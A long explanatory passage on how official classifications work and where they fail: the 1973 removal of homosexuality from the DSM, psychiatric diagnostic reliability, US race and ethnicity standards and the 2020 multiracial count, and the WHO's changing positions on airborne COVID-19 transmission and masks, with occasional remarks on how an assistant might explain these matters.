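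Governments use the ICD to count causes of death, and health insurers use its codes to decide what to reimburse, as PAHO's *WHO's new International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) comes into effect* explains. DSM-5-TR includes ICD-10 codes so that American clinicians can bill for their work. Courts rely on the manuals too. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a Texas court had wrongly disregarded current medical standards, including the DSM's, when it decided that a prisoner was not intellectually disabled and could be executed.

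The criteria for a disorder are a measurement convention. Whether a patient has the symptoms is a question of fact that a clinician can get wrong. An insurer or a court may then give the patient a status based on the diagnosis.

### How homosexuality left the DSM

The first DSM, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces this to psychoanalysts who generalized from their patients to all gay people. Researchers who studied other people got different results. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. Most American psychiatrists ignored this research.

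Gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. According to Bayer's *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1987), the programme chair quickly agreed to give them their own panel at the 1971 meeting after a go-between warned that protesters might otherwise disrupt the entire meeting. The speakers told psychiatrists about the stigma that the diagnosis of homosexuality caused. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist, John Fryer, spoke in disguise as "Dr H. Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

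Meanwhile, an APA committee was reviewing the diagnosis of homosexuality. Robert Spitzer, who led the work, looked for what mental disorders had in common. He concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or a general impairment in social functioning, and that homosexuality did not. On 15 December 1973 the APA's 15-member board voted to remove the diagnosis, with two abstentions and nobody against, according to Alturi's *Behind the movement that brought homosexuality and psychiatry's power to a vote*.

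Psychoanalysts who disagreed petitioned for a members' referendum. In April 1974 the New York Times reported that the board had won by 5,854 votes to 3,810, with 367 abstentions. The winning votes made up 58 per cent of the ballots but came from only about a third of the 17,910 eligible members. Eight psychiatrists soon demanded a new vote (Kihss, 1974, *8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness*). They objected that activists had conceived and paid for a letter, signed by APA leaders, that urged members to support the board.

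When the APA removed homosexuality from its manual in 1973, it introduced "sexual orientation disturbance" for people distressed by their same-sex attractions. It renamed that diagnosis in 1980 and removed it in 1987. The WHO removed homosexuality from the ICD in the tenth revision, which governments adopted in 1990, but kept a category for people distressed by their sexual orientation until ICD-11. An assistant that says homosexuality stopped being an official mental disorder in 1973 should therefore specify that it means the American manual.

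### Correction or capitulation?

Critics of the 1973 decision say politics determined a diagnosis. They can point to the threats, and to a definition of disorder that was new when Spitzer applied it. According to Time's *The Sexes*, Spitzer also argued that the change would remove a justification for denying gay people their civil rights, an argument that has no bearing on whether they were ill. Even Drescher, who supports the removal, attributes the replacement diagnoses to political compromise.

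Many critics also argue that a vote can't settle a scientific question. Drescher replies that the opponents of removal asked for the referendum, and that members voted on whether to uphold the board's decision, not on the diagnosis itself. The first point is fair, but the second matters little because a vote against the board would have restored the diagnosis.

Supporters say that politics corrected a mistake. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, note that no single discovery caused the change. The protests started a debate, which psychiatrists carried on for three years in journals, committees and conferences.

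The supporters have the better case, mainly because the old diagnosis rested on a false factual claim. Psychiatrists had believed that gay men were all severely disturbed, and Hooker's results contradicted this. The protests explain why the APA looked at the evidence when it did, but they didn't change the test results. The original listing was also subject to outside influence, since religious and legal prohibitions of homosexuality are much older than psychiatry.

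But someone who thought any departure from reproductive sex was a disorder could have accepted all of Hooker's data. So the APA also had to decide what a disorder is, and its decision to require distress or impairment was partly a value judgement. It seems a good one, because without that requirement it's hard to see why lifelong celibacy wouldn't be a disorder too.

### Can the facts be separated from the values?

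The best-known attempt to define disorder is Jerome Wakefield's "The Concept of Mental Disorder" (1992), which defines it as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction is the failure of some mechanism in the body or mind to do what it evolved to do. Whether someone has a dysfunction is a matter of fact, but whether it is harmful depends on the values of their society. Both conditions are necessary. Illiteracy is harmful in most modern societies, but it isn't a disorder in someone who was never taught to read, because it doesn't come from a dysfunction. A harmless abnormality in an organ isn't a disorder either.

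Wakefield's account explains some notorious mistakes. In the 19th century an American doctor invented "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made slaves run away. On Wakefield's account this diagnosis was factually wrong, whatever slaveholders valued, because nothing in a person who flees slavery has malfunctioned. The account also shows why the debate about whether homosexuality is a disorder didn't need a theory of its causes. Even if somebody proved that homosexuality involved an evolutionary dysfunction, it would not be a disorder unless it was also harmful in itself, and harm caused by other people's hostility doesn't count.

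The main difficulty is that nobody knows what most mental mechanisms evolved to do. Scott Lilienfeld and Lori Marino objected in 1995 that many mental abilities are by-products of evolution with no evolved function. Some disorders may also be normal responses in the wrong setting, such as a fear of snakes in a city that has none. So Wakefield can identify which part of a dispute is factual, but often can't resolve that part.

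### Asperger's, gaming and grief

In 2013 DSM-5 merged Asperger's disorder with several related diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder. Some people worried that they would lose their diagnosis. In trials at two clinics, the share of patients with one of these diagnoses rose from 23 to 24 per cent at one and fell from 26 to 19 per cent at the other, where many of the patients who no longer qualified met the criteria for a new communication disorder. ICD-11 has made the same merger, but a doctor in a country that uses ICD-10 can still record Asperger's syndrome. The change does not mean that someone diagnosed in 2005 has recovered or was misdiagnosed. An assistant should explain the change without correcting people who still use "Asperger's" for themselves.

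Gaming disorder is new in ICD-11. The criteria are loss of control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite harm, usually for at least a year and with serious effects on the person's life. In 2017 Espen Aarseth and colleagues published an open letter against the proposal to include it. They argued that the research was of poor quality, that the criteria borrowed too much from drug addiction and gambling, and that the diagnosis would stigmatise healthy players. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in 2018 that clinicians already had patients who needed treatment, and that a recognised diagnosis would help them get it. These arguments only partly conflict, because there can be patients who need help even if gaming is only a symptom of, say, depression. The APA has been more cautious, and lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for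 further study.

Both manuals now include prolonged grief disorder, an intense and disabling longing for, or preoccupation with, someone who has died. ICD-11 sets a minimum of six months after the death, and DSM-5-TR sets 12 months for adults. A widow who is still unable to function after nine months could have the disorder under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5-TR. A shorter minimum lets people get treatment sooner, but includes more people who would have recovered without it. If a widow asks an assistant about this, it should give both minimums and not suggest that she must wait for either before seeking help.

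### Do two clinicians give the same diagnosis?

A category is of little use if clinicians can't agree on who belongs in it. The simplest measure is how often two of them agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose each of two clinicians diagnoses depression in 30 per cent of patients, completely at random. They will agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent of patients. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

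$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. If the clinicians agree on 70 per cent of patients and would agree on 58 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29.

Before publishing DSM-5, the APA tested its criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, using their normal methods. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.28 for major depression in adults. In a clinic where 30 per cent of patients receive the diagnosis, these values would mean:

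| Diagnosis | Kappa | Second clinician diagnoses it if the first did (%) | Second clinician diagnoses it if the first did not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 | 77 | 10 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 50 | 22 |

So if one clinician diagnosed major depression, there was about an even chance that another would too. This was partly because many patients had several conditions. One clinician might diagnose both PTSD and depression, while a colleague thought that PTSD explained all the symptoms. Agreement scores also varied by site, from 0.13 to 0.42 for adult depression. When a user reports that two psychiatrists disagreed about whether they have depression, an assistant shouldn't assume that one of them was careless.

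*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychiatrists have lowered their standards. In the 1970s, researchers called agreement between clinicians satisfactory only if kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.7, but the DSM-5 researchers called 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Kappa for schizophrenia was 0.81 in the trials of DSM-III, published in 1980, and 0.46 in those of DSM-5. That comparison probably exaggerates the decline, because in a third of the DSM-III cases both clinicians rated the same interview, so the patient couldn't tell them different things. Agreement isn't much better in other branches of medicine, where doctors who read the same X-rays or scans often have kappas between 0.4 and 0.6.

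Boberg and colleagues also gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries and asked for an ICD-10 diagnosis. Two doctors agreed about 55 per cent of the time, or 0.48 on a scale similar to kappa. Experience made no significant difference. While 94 per cent of the doctors recognised bipolar disorder, only 37 per cent gave the expected diagnosis for one of the schizophrenia cases.

### Agreement about what?

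Clinicians can agree perfectly on a diagnosis even if the category is a bad one. Doctors with thermometers agree about who has a fever, for example, but fever is not a single disease. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), made this criticism of the DSM in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), weeks before DSM-5 appeared. He called the manual "at best, a dictionary". Its diagnoses rested on agreement about clusters of symptoms rather than on any laboratory measure, as though cardiologists classified heart disease by type of chest pain. He announced that NIMH would move its research away from DSM categories and collect genetic, brain-imaging and behavioural data for a new system.

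David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, replied that such a system was still "disappointingly distant" and that psychiatrists had patients to treat in the meantime, according to Psychiatric News' *David Kupfer, M.D., Responds to Criticism of DSM-5 by NIMH Director* (2013). Insel had admitted that the data for a replacement didn't exist. The WHO took a similar view to Kupfer's when it developed ICD-11. *Do We Need a Novel Framework for Classifying Psychopathology?* explains that the WHO wanted categories that clinicians everywhere could use, as well as to capture the scientific truth about mental disorders.

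These are legitimate aims. A category can help a clinician choose a treatment even if it lumps together several illnesses with different causes. But lumping them together limits what an AI can infer from a diagnosis. For example, sleeplessness and poor concentration are among the symptoms that define major depression, so "You can't sleep or concentrate because you have major depression" mostly describes the problem rather than explaining it. The cause may be unknown.

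### Who pays the panel members?

Davis, Diianni and colleagues, in *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR*, searched a federal database of industry payments for 92 American physicians who had worked on that edition of the manual, which is the current one. Between 2016 and 2019, 55 of them received a total of $14.2 million. About 71 per cent of the money was for research, and the 12 people who worked on movement disorders caused by medication received $8.4 million of it, according to The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding*.

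The APA told The Transmitter that decision-makers could not receive more than $5,000 from industry and that an independent committee had reviewed the other contributors' interests. Alan Schatzberg, who edited the chapter on movement disorders, said it would be hard to find enough experts without industry ties. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the study, doesn't allege deliberate wrongdoing, but she says outsiders can't tell whether the money affected the text because the APA did not publish its deliberations.

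The payments are a reason for caution, but they don't show that any particular entry is wrong. Drug companies usually gain when a diagnosis covers more people, so a panel with ties to them deserves more trust when it narrows a diagnosis than when it widens one. Allen Frances, who chaired the DSM-IV task force, thinks money is the smaller problem. He says in MDedge's *DSM-5-TR Panel Members Received $14M in Undisclosed Industry Funding* that specialists with an intense interest in a diagnosis will always favour expanding it. If he is right, banning industry payments would not be enough to remove the bias towards wider diagnoses.

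### Thirty-one million new patients

Blood pressure is far easier to measure than depression, but a committee still has to decide how high is too high. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. A person with a reading of 134/84 became hypertensive even though their body hadn't changed. The new threshold added 31.3 million American adults to those considered hypertensive, according to HCPLive's *New Hypertension Guidelines Controversial But Beneficial*, and raised the share with hypertension from about 32 to 46 per cent.

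The share for whom the guideline recommended drugs rose much less, from about 34 to 36 per cent, because most people newly classed as hypertensive were at low enough risk to start with diet and exercise. The study that HCPLive describes estimated that meeting the guideline in full would prevent 334,000 deaths a year. That figure assumes everyone reaches their target, which will not happen, and it includes the benefit of all treatment under the guideline, not just the benefit of the new label.

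The danger from high blood pressure increases gradually, with no gap in the readings to mark where hypertension begins, so choosing a threshold means weighing the benefits of treatment against its side effects and costs. Trials can show how many heart attacks a treatment prevents, but not how many it must prevent to justify the side effects. European cardiologists looked at much the same evidence as the Americans and kept their threshold at 140/90. An assistant should tell someone with a reading of 134/84 that it counts as hypertension under American guidelines but not European ones, and then discuss their actual risk. Researchers comparing rates of hypertension over time still need a single threshold.

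### The next DSM

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published five papers on the manual's future. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) describes a proposal to assess patients in four parts: their circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many conditions. The committee would add biological markers as the evidence for them improves, which partly addresses Insel's criticism. It also proposed changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific", although a new name would not make the categories more valid.

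The next edition of the DSM will be an online "living document" that the APA can update more easily, with no strict timetable, according to WBHM (2026). Until it appears, DSM-5-TR remains in force. Mirhom (2026), in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?*, argues for adding postpartum psychosis, which clinicians currently have to record as a form of another disorder. An assistant could truthfully tell a worried family that the DSM has no separate diagnosis of that name, but the family might conclude that the condition isn't real, when it is an emergency that needs immediate medical help.

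## What do official race and ethnicity categories establish?

Most people choose their own race on a government form, and the form only limits their options. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets those options for every federal agency in Statistical Policy Directive 15. The categories are a measurement convention, and OMB disclaims much of what people infer from them.

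### Three versions of the directive

OMB issued its first standards for race and ethnicity data in 1977, largely because agencies needed consistent data to enforce new civil rights laws. The standards had four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity rather than a race, so a Hispanic person could be of any race. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) put Asians and Pacific Islanders in separate categories and allowed people to choose more than one race.

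OMB's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced the separate race and ethnicity questions with one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" People can select any number of its seven categories. Five are the races from the 1997 standard, and "Hispanic or Latino" is now a category of the same kind. The seventh is new and covers people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom agencies count as White under the 1997 standard.

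OMB combined the questions mainly because the separate ones worked badly for Hispanic people. In the 2020 census, 43.5 per cent of them either gave no race or were counted only under "Some Other Race", a leftover category. When the Census Bureau tested a combined question on a sample of 1.2 million homes in 2015, far fewer Hispanic people chose that category.

Some critics feared that Afro-Latinos would now select only "Hispanic or Latino" and not be counted as Black. The 2015 test found no significant difference between the two formats. But in later interviews with Afro-Latinos, about half selected only "Hispanic or Latino", although they had also selected "Black" when they were recruited. The interviews give the concern some basis, but they can't show how common this is, so the large 2015 test is better evidence about the totals.

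The 2015 test also helped OMB decide who belongs in the new category. Some commenters wanted it to name Armenians and Somalis explicitly. When the test offered the category, only 12.6 per cent of Armenian respondents chose it, and no Somali respondents did, so OMB left both groups out of its examples.

OMB calls the categories "socio-political constructs" and says it isn't trying to define race or ethnicity biologically or genetically. It also says that nobody may use them to decide who is eligible for a federal programme, and that the American Indian category doesn't measure tribal enrolment. Enrolling in a tribe gives a person a status that ticking a box on a survey does not.

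### Two standards at once

The 2024 standard is in force, but most agencies don't have to use it yet. OMB (2025) said the revisions "continue to be in effect" while it postponed the deadlines. Agencies now have until March 2027 to submit plans for changing their forms, according to OMB (2026), and until 28 September 2029 to make the changes, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

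In December 2025 Mark Calabria, the US chief statistician, said the government was reviewing the changes to its 1997 standard for race and ethnicity data. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) described this as the first public confirmation that the government might drop them. The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in its largest survey, the American Community Survey, in 2027, but in May 2026 it announced that it would keep the 1997 standard, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports.

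In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Census Bureau proposed in September to leave questions about race and ethnicity out of the 2030 census, which it says should be "colorblind". Other surveys could still include these questions. The public submitted 149,928 comments before the 2 November deadline, according to the campaign site Hands Off Our Census (2026), and the bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027. Whether politics is driving these changes bears on the bureau's independence rather than on what the categories mean.

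As of December 2026, the question "Does the US government count Arabs as white?" has no single answer, because the current standard gives them a separate category but the American Community Survey still counts them as White. A model trained on the 2024 announcements could easily describe the change as complete.

If the Census Bureau does switch to a separate Middle Eastern or North African category, the official White population will fall by millions through reclassification alone. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, estimates that the group numbers between 3.1 and 5.2 million, depending on how researchers use ancestry, race and language to count them.

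### The multiracial boom of 2020

The census counted 9 million Americans as multiracial in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020 (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*), an increase of 276 per cent. Over the same decade, the "White alone" population fell by 8.6 per cent, according to Census Bureau figures quoted in The Blaze's *2020 census showed massive spike in multiracial population*.

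Both censuses used the 1997 categories, but the Census Bureau had changed the form and how it processed the answers. In 2020 it gave people space for the first time to write in their family's origins, and it used what they wrote to classify them (Fortune, 2025). In the crucial step, described in *The Multiracial Complication* (Starr and Pao, 2024), the bureau's algorithm recoded people as multiracial if they marked one race and then wrote an origin it didn't recognise as part of that race. For example, someone who marked only White and wrote "Mexican" was counted as White and Some Other Race.

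Imagine a town of 1,000 people who all tick the same race boxes in both censuses, with 800 marking only White and 20 marking two races. In 2020, 50 of the 800 also write in a Latin American origin and are therefore counted as multiracial. The White-alone population falls from 800 to 750, or by about 6 per cent, and the multiracial population rises from 20 to 70, or by 250 per cent.

To see how much of the national increase came from the new method, compare the census with the American Community Survey, which still used the old one in 2019. The multiracial share was 2.9 per cent in the 2010 census, 3.4 per cent in the 2019 survey and 10.2 per cent in the 2020 census, according to Contreras and Princeton SPIA's *Research Record*. The part of the decade's rise that appeared in the final year is therefore

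$$\frac{10.2 - 3.4}{10.2 - 2.9} = \frac{6.8}{7.3} \approx 93\%$$

This is only a rough guide to the effect of the new method, because the survey and the census differ in other ways. But it's very unlikely that nearly 7 per cent of Americans began to see themselves as multiracial within a year. Starr and Pao conclude that the boom was mostly fictitious. The Census Bureau attributes a "substantial share" of it to better design and processing and the rest to demographic change. That probably overstates the role of demographic change.

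The White figures show the same effect:

| Group | 2010 (millions) | 2020 (millions) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White alone | 223.6 | 204.3 | −8.6 |
| White and another race | 7.5 | 31.1 | +316 |
| White, alone or in combination | 231.0 | 235.4 | +1.9 |

Someone could use this census to say either that the White population shrank or that it grew. Hispanic people accounted for about 14 million of the 19 million drop in the White-alone group, which is what the recoding would produce. Some of the decline was probably real, since non-Hispanic White Americans are older on average and have had more deaths than births since the mid-2010s.

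The bureau could decide to call anyone with a European and a Mexican origin multiracial without saying anything false, although Starr and Pao object that a person's origins are not the same as their identity. But "the multiracial population almost quadrupled" is a factual claim about change, so both counts need to use the same method. An assistant that gives the 276 per cent figure should say in the same sentence that most of the increase came from a change in method.

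### Other countries' categories

French law generally forbids collecting data on people's racial or ethnic origin. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use objective facts such as birthplace, but could not be based on race or ethnic origin. Researchers therefore mostly use nationality and the countries where people and their parents were born. These data don't identify many grandchildren of immigrants, even if employers still treat them as foreign.

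Brazil's census asks for "colour or race" and offers white, black, brown (*parda*), yellow and indigenous. Brown was the largest group in 2022, at 45.3 per cent. The answers depend heavily on appearance, so a brother and sister can reasonably choose different colours. The census has no separate multiracial box, and many Brazilians with mixed ancestry call themselves white.

Canada's employment equity law defines "visible minorities" as people, other than Aboriginal peoples, who are "non-Caucasian in race or non-white in colour". Because the category excludes Indigenous people, it doesn't cover everyone who isn't white.

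A woman whose parents were both born in Lebanon would probably fall into these categories:

| System | Category |
|---|---|
| United States, 1997 standard | White |
| United States, 2024 standard | Middle Eastern or North African |
| Canada | Arab, which is a visible minority |
| Brazil | White, if she chooses as most Lebanese Brazilians do |
| France | No racial category, but a survey may record her parents' birthplace |

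If a user asks whether Brazil or the United States has a larger share of white people, an assistant can give both official figures, but they aren't directly comparable because they are based on different questions. Birthplace is a better basis for international comparisons, though it measures migration, not race.

### Is it better not to count?

Civil rights groups argue that nobody can detect discrimination against a group without knowing who is in it. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, says it depends on census data to investigate and win voting-rights cases. To show that a map splits up Latino voters, for instance, lawyers need to know where Latinos live. Meghan Maury-Fox, who helped develop the 2024 standard, told Talking Points Memo that race data also showed Black and Latino Americans were using food assistance less than their eligibility would predict. The gap doesn't prove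 discrimination. Maury-Fox points out that language barriers might explain part of it, and more detailed categories would help researchers find out.

Critics of official categories argue that they encourage people to treat one another as members of races. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in July 2026 to propose ending a 60-year-old rule that requires large employers to report the race and sex of their workers. The commission argues that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and may promote discrimination, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, argues that racial targets and racially drawn districts couldn't exist without an official scheme for sorting people.

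The same figures on race can support a discrimination case or a quota. But discrimination can persist without official racial categories, as it does in France. In a large French experiment published in 2021, fictitious job applications with North African-sounding names were about 32 per cent less likely to get a response than equivalent applications with French-sounding names. Researchers can therefore detect some discrimination without asking anyone's race. They can't use this method to find out whether a particular company promotes its Black employees, because it only measures how employers respond to fictitious applicants.

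Some evidence suggests that counting people by ethnicity hardens divisions. Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh, in "Census Enumeration and Group Conflict" (2017), found more ethnic conflict in countries whose censuses recorded ethnicity. It is hard to tell which caused the other, since a divided country has more reason to count its groups. A more concrete danger is that governments will use the data against people. In 1942, US officials used census tabulations to help locate Japanese Americans for removal to camps. This is a strong argument for keeping answers confidential and not publishing figures on very small areas, but a weaker argument against national statistics.

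### Chosen and assigned identity

A survey of how people identify can miscount the people exposed to discrimination. A landlord who turns away a Black applicant acts on the applicant's perceived race, not their census answer. Strangers may treat someone who identifies as both Black and White simply as Black.

OMB prefers people to report their own race, but also allows answers from someone who knows them, existing records or an observer's judgement. Mixing these methods can produce false results. Funeral directors, who fill in US death certificates, have often recorded Native Americans as White. Suppose 100 people who called themselves Native American in the census die, and funeral directors record 30 of them as White. Dividing the other 70 deaths by the group's census population makes its death rate look 30 per cent too low.

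Brazil has to handle the difference openly because it reserves university places partly by colour. Applicants declare their own colour, and many universities then have a committee check the declaration against the applicant's appearance rather than ancestry. In the United States, Contreras notes that the Census Bureau hasn't said whether government records would replace people's own answers in 2030. If they did, the 2030 figures would not be comparable with those from 2020, even if the category names stayed the same.

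### Questions about ancestry and genes

Someone with one Korean great-grandparent can choose whether to tick "Asian", because OMB requires no particular share of ancestry and no proof. The categories can show how many people identify as Asian and how their incomes compare with other groups', but not where a particular person's ancestors lived.

An assistant could go wrong by treating OMB's disclaimer about genetics as a scientific finding. OMB says it didn't define the categories genetically, but they are still statistically related to genes. Hua Tang and colleagues (2005) sorted 3,636 people into clusters by genetic similarity, and the clusters matched people's self-identified group in all but five cases. Such close agreement isn't surprising, because the participants belonged to four groups whose ancestors came largely from widely separated parts of the world or, for Hispanic participants,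 from a particular mixture of them.

Group averages are a poor guide to individuals. African Americans have roughly a quarter European ancestry on average, but the share varies widely from person to person, and ancestry varies even more among Latinos. Particular genes don't follow the boundaries of the categories either. The sickle-cell gene is common where malaria was common, including much of West Africa and parts of Greece and India, and is rare in much of southern Africa. If a couple asks an assistant whether their child could inherit sickle-cell disease, it should suggest a blood test for both of them, regardless of their official race or ethnicity.

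## What follows from official scientific positions that were later reversed?

A health agency's statement about how a virus spreads is a factual claim, unlike OMB's race categories, and some well-known claims of this kind turned out to be wrong. People often cite these errors as a reason to stop believing official bodies. The strength of that reason depends on what went wrong, how common such errors are, and what other sources people could have believed.

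### "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne"

In February 2020 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told a press conference that the new coronavirus was airborne. He soon corrected himself, saying that "airborne" was a "military word" and that he had meant the virus spread through droplets (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021, *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*). On 28 March the WHO posted on Twitter that it was a "FACT" that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne", because the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air.

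The next day, the WHO issued a more careful scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). It said that droplets and contact were the main routes "according to current evidence", and that airborne spread was possible during some medical procedures. It also noted that the US and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. Someone who read only the tweet would not have known that official bodies disagreed.

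Lidia Morawska, a physicist who studies airborne particles, emailed the WHO with a group of colleagues on 1 April and presented their evidence at a video meeting two days later, according to Medical Brief. They went public in July, when Morawska and Milton (2020) published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*. With the support of 239 scientists, they wrote that people could inhale the virus from tiny droplets across a room. One of their examples was an outbreak at a restaurant in China, where the virus infected people at three tables although video recordings showed no contact between the infected diner and the other parties.

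The WHO then changed its wording in steps, which *Changing views of how COVID spreads* sets out:

| Date | The WHO's position on spread outside medical procedures |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | Not airborne |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range spread by aerosols (tiny airborne particles) in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can happen in such rooms |
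| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay in the air or travel more than a metre |
| 23 December 2021 | The same, now with the word "airborne" |

Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the evidence had justified the October 2020 step much earlier (Nogrady, 2024). In the meantime, official advice had concentrated on washing hands and cleaning surfaces rather than ventilation. The WHO also did little to publicise the changes. It began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022).

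### Was it only about the word?

Part of the dispute was about the definition of "airborne", and the two sides could have disagreed about that even if they had agreed on how every particle travelled. In its March brief, the WHO counted transmission as airborne only if the particles were smaller than about 5 micrometres, could stay in the air for a long time and could infect people more than a metre away. By that definition, someone infected by inhaling tiny particles from a friend half a metre away has not caught an airborne infection, though many aerosol scientists would say they have.

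Hospitals normally respond to an airborne disease with isolation rooms and respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. Respirators were scarce in early 2020, so the WHO had a reason to avoid the word "airborne" that was unrelated to how the virus spread.

But the definition doesn't justify the March tweet, because the WHO also claimed that droplets fall quickly. A small droplet falls at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter. In still air, a water droplet 50 micrometres across takes about 20 seconds to fall 1.5 metres, one of 10 micrometres takes about eight minutes, and one of 5 micrometres takes about half an hour. Falling speed doesn't change abruptly at 5 micrometres, and Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over* notes that the cut-off had no basis in modern science. The restaurant infections were also hard to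 explain without airborne spread, even as the WHO defined it.

The WHO also made a reasoning error when it treated the fact that most infections occurred between close contacts as evidence for droplet transmission. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that aerosols, too, are most concentrated near the person who exhales them, so both theories predict that pattern.

The clearest sign of a problem is that the WHO asked for stronger proof of airborne transmission, which it doubted, than of transmission from surfaces. Its July brief, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), said that nobody had demonstrated aerosol transmission outside medical procedures. It also admitted that no report had directly demonstrated transmission from contaminated surfaces, but called that route likely because the virus survived on surfaces and similar viruses spread that way. Morawska and Milton had offered much the same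 kind of evidence for airborne transmission, and had admitted that the evidence was incomplete for every route.

Why the WHO did so is less certain. Jimenez and colleagues blame a dogma dating from 1910, when the health official Charles Chapin persuaded his profession that diseases rarely spread through the air. Greenhalgh and colleagues point out that hospital clinicians dominated the WHO's advisory group. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from people who had argued for airborne transmission, and Morawska is one of Jimenez's co-authors.

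The WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) changed the definition itself. Airborne transmission now means inhaling infectious particles of any size, at any distance from their source. Particles that land directly in someone's mouth, nose or eyes count as "direct deposition". Morawska and Milton were among the experts the WHO consulted, and four major public health agencies supported the new terms. The WHO stressed that the new definition doesn't oblige hospitals to take full airborne precautions against every disease it covers. That makes it easier to use the word "airborne" accurately, although some of the experts still worried about the cost if hospitals took them anyway.

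The WHO corrected a factual error between 2020 and 2021 and changed a convention in 2024. An assistant that describes the episode as a misunderstanding about terminology would understate the WHO's error.

### The change in mask advice

In April 2020 the WHO said there was no evidence that masks could protect healthy people in the community, and warned that widespread use might cause shortages, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*. On 5 June it advised governments to encourage masks where the virus was widespread and people couldn't easily keep their distance (Medical Xpress' *Wear masks in public, says WHO in new coronavirus advice* (2020)). The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) listed what had changed, including new information about people who spread the virus without symptoms.

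Advice depends on trade-offs and supplies as well as facts, so it can change even if nobody was wrong. If masks are scarce and nurses need them, telling the public not to buy them may be right even if masks work. "No evidence" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that good studies found no benefit or that there were hardly any good studies. In April 2020 the second meaning was closer to the truth, but many people thought studies had found no benefit.

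The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its mask advice in April 2020. In *Crisis Messaging Journeys*, Ammari (2025) analysed 275,124 tweets about the agency and found that people saved its earlier statements as "receipts" and used them to attack later ones. If an assistant gives only the latest advice, users who remember the old advice have to guess why it changed.

### Peanuts and the LEAP trial

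In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of babies at high risk of allergies to keep peanuts away from them until the age of three. British officials had given similar advice in 1998. No randomised trial had tested the idea, though it seemed sensible to delay contact with a dangerous food. The academy withdrew its advice in 2008 for lack of evidence.

That year George Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish schoolchildren in Britain as in Israel, where babies often eat peanut snacks. This suggested that, contrary to the old advice, eating peanuts early might help prevent the allergy. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers needed an experiment.

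In the LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in 2015, they recruited 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They assigned the babies at random either to avoid peanuts until the age of five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week. They excluded babies who already reacted strongly to peanut in a skin test. These are the results at the age of five:

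| Skin test at the start | Children analysed | Allergic after avoiding peanuts (%) | Allergic after eating peanuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 530 | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| Mild reaction | 98 | 35.3 | 10.6 |

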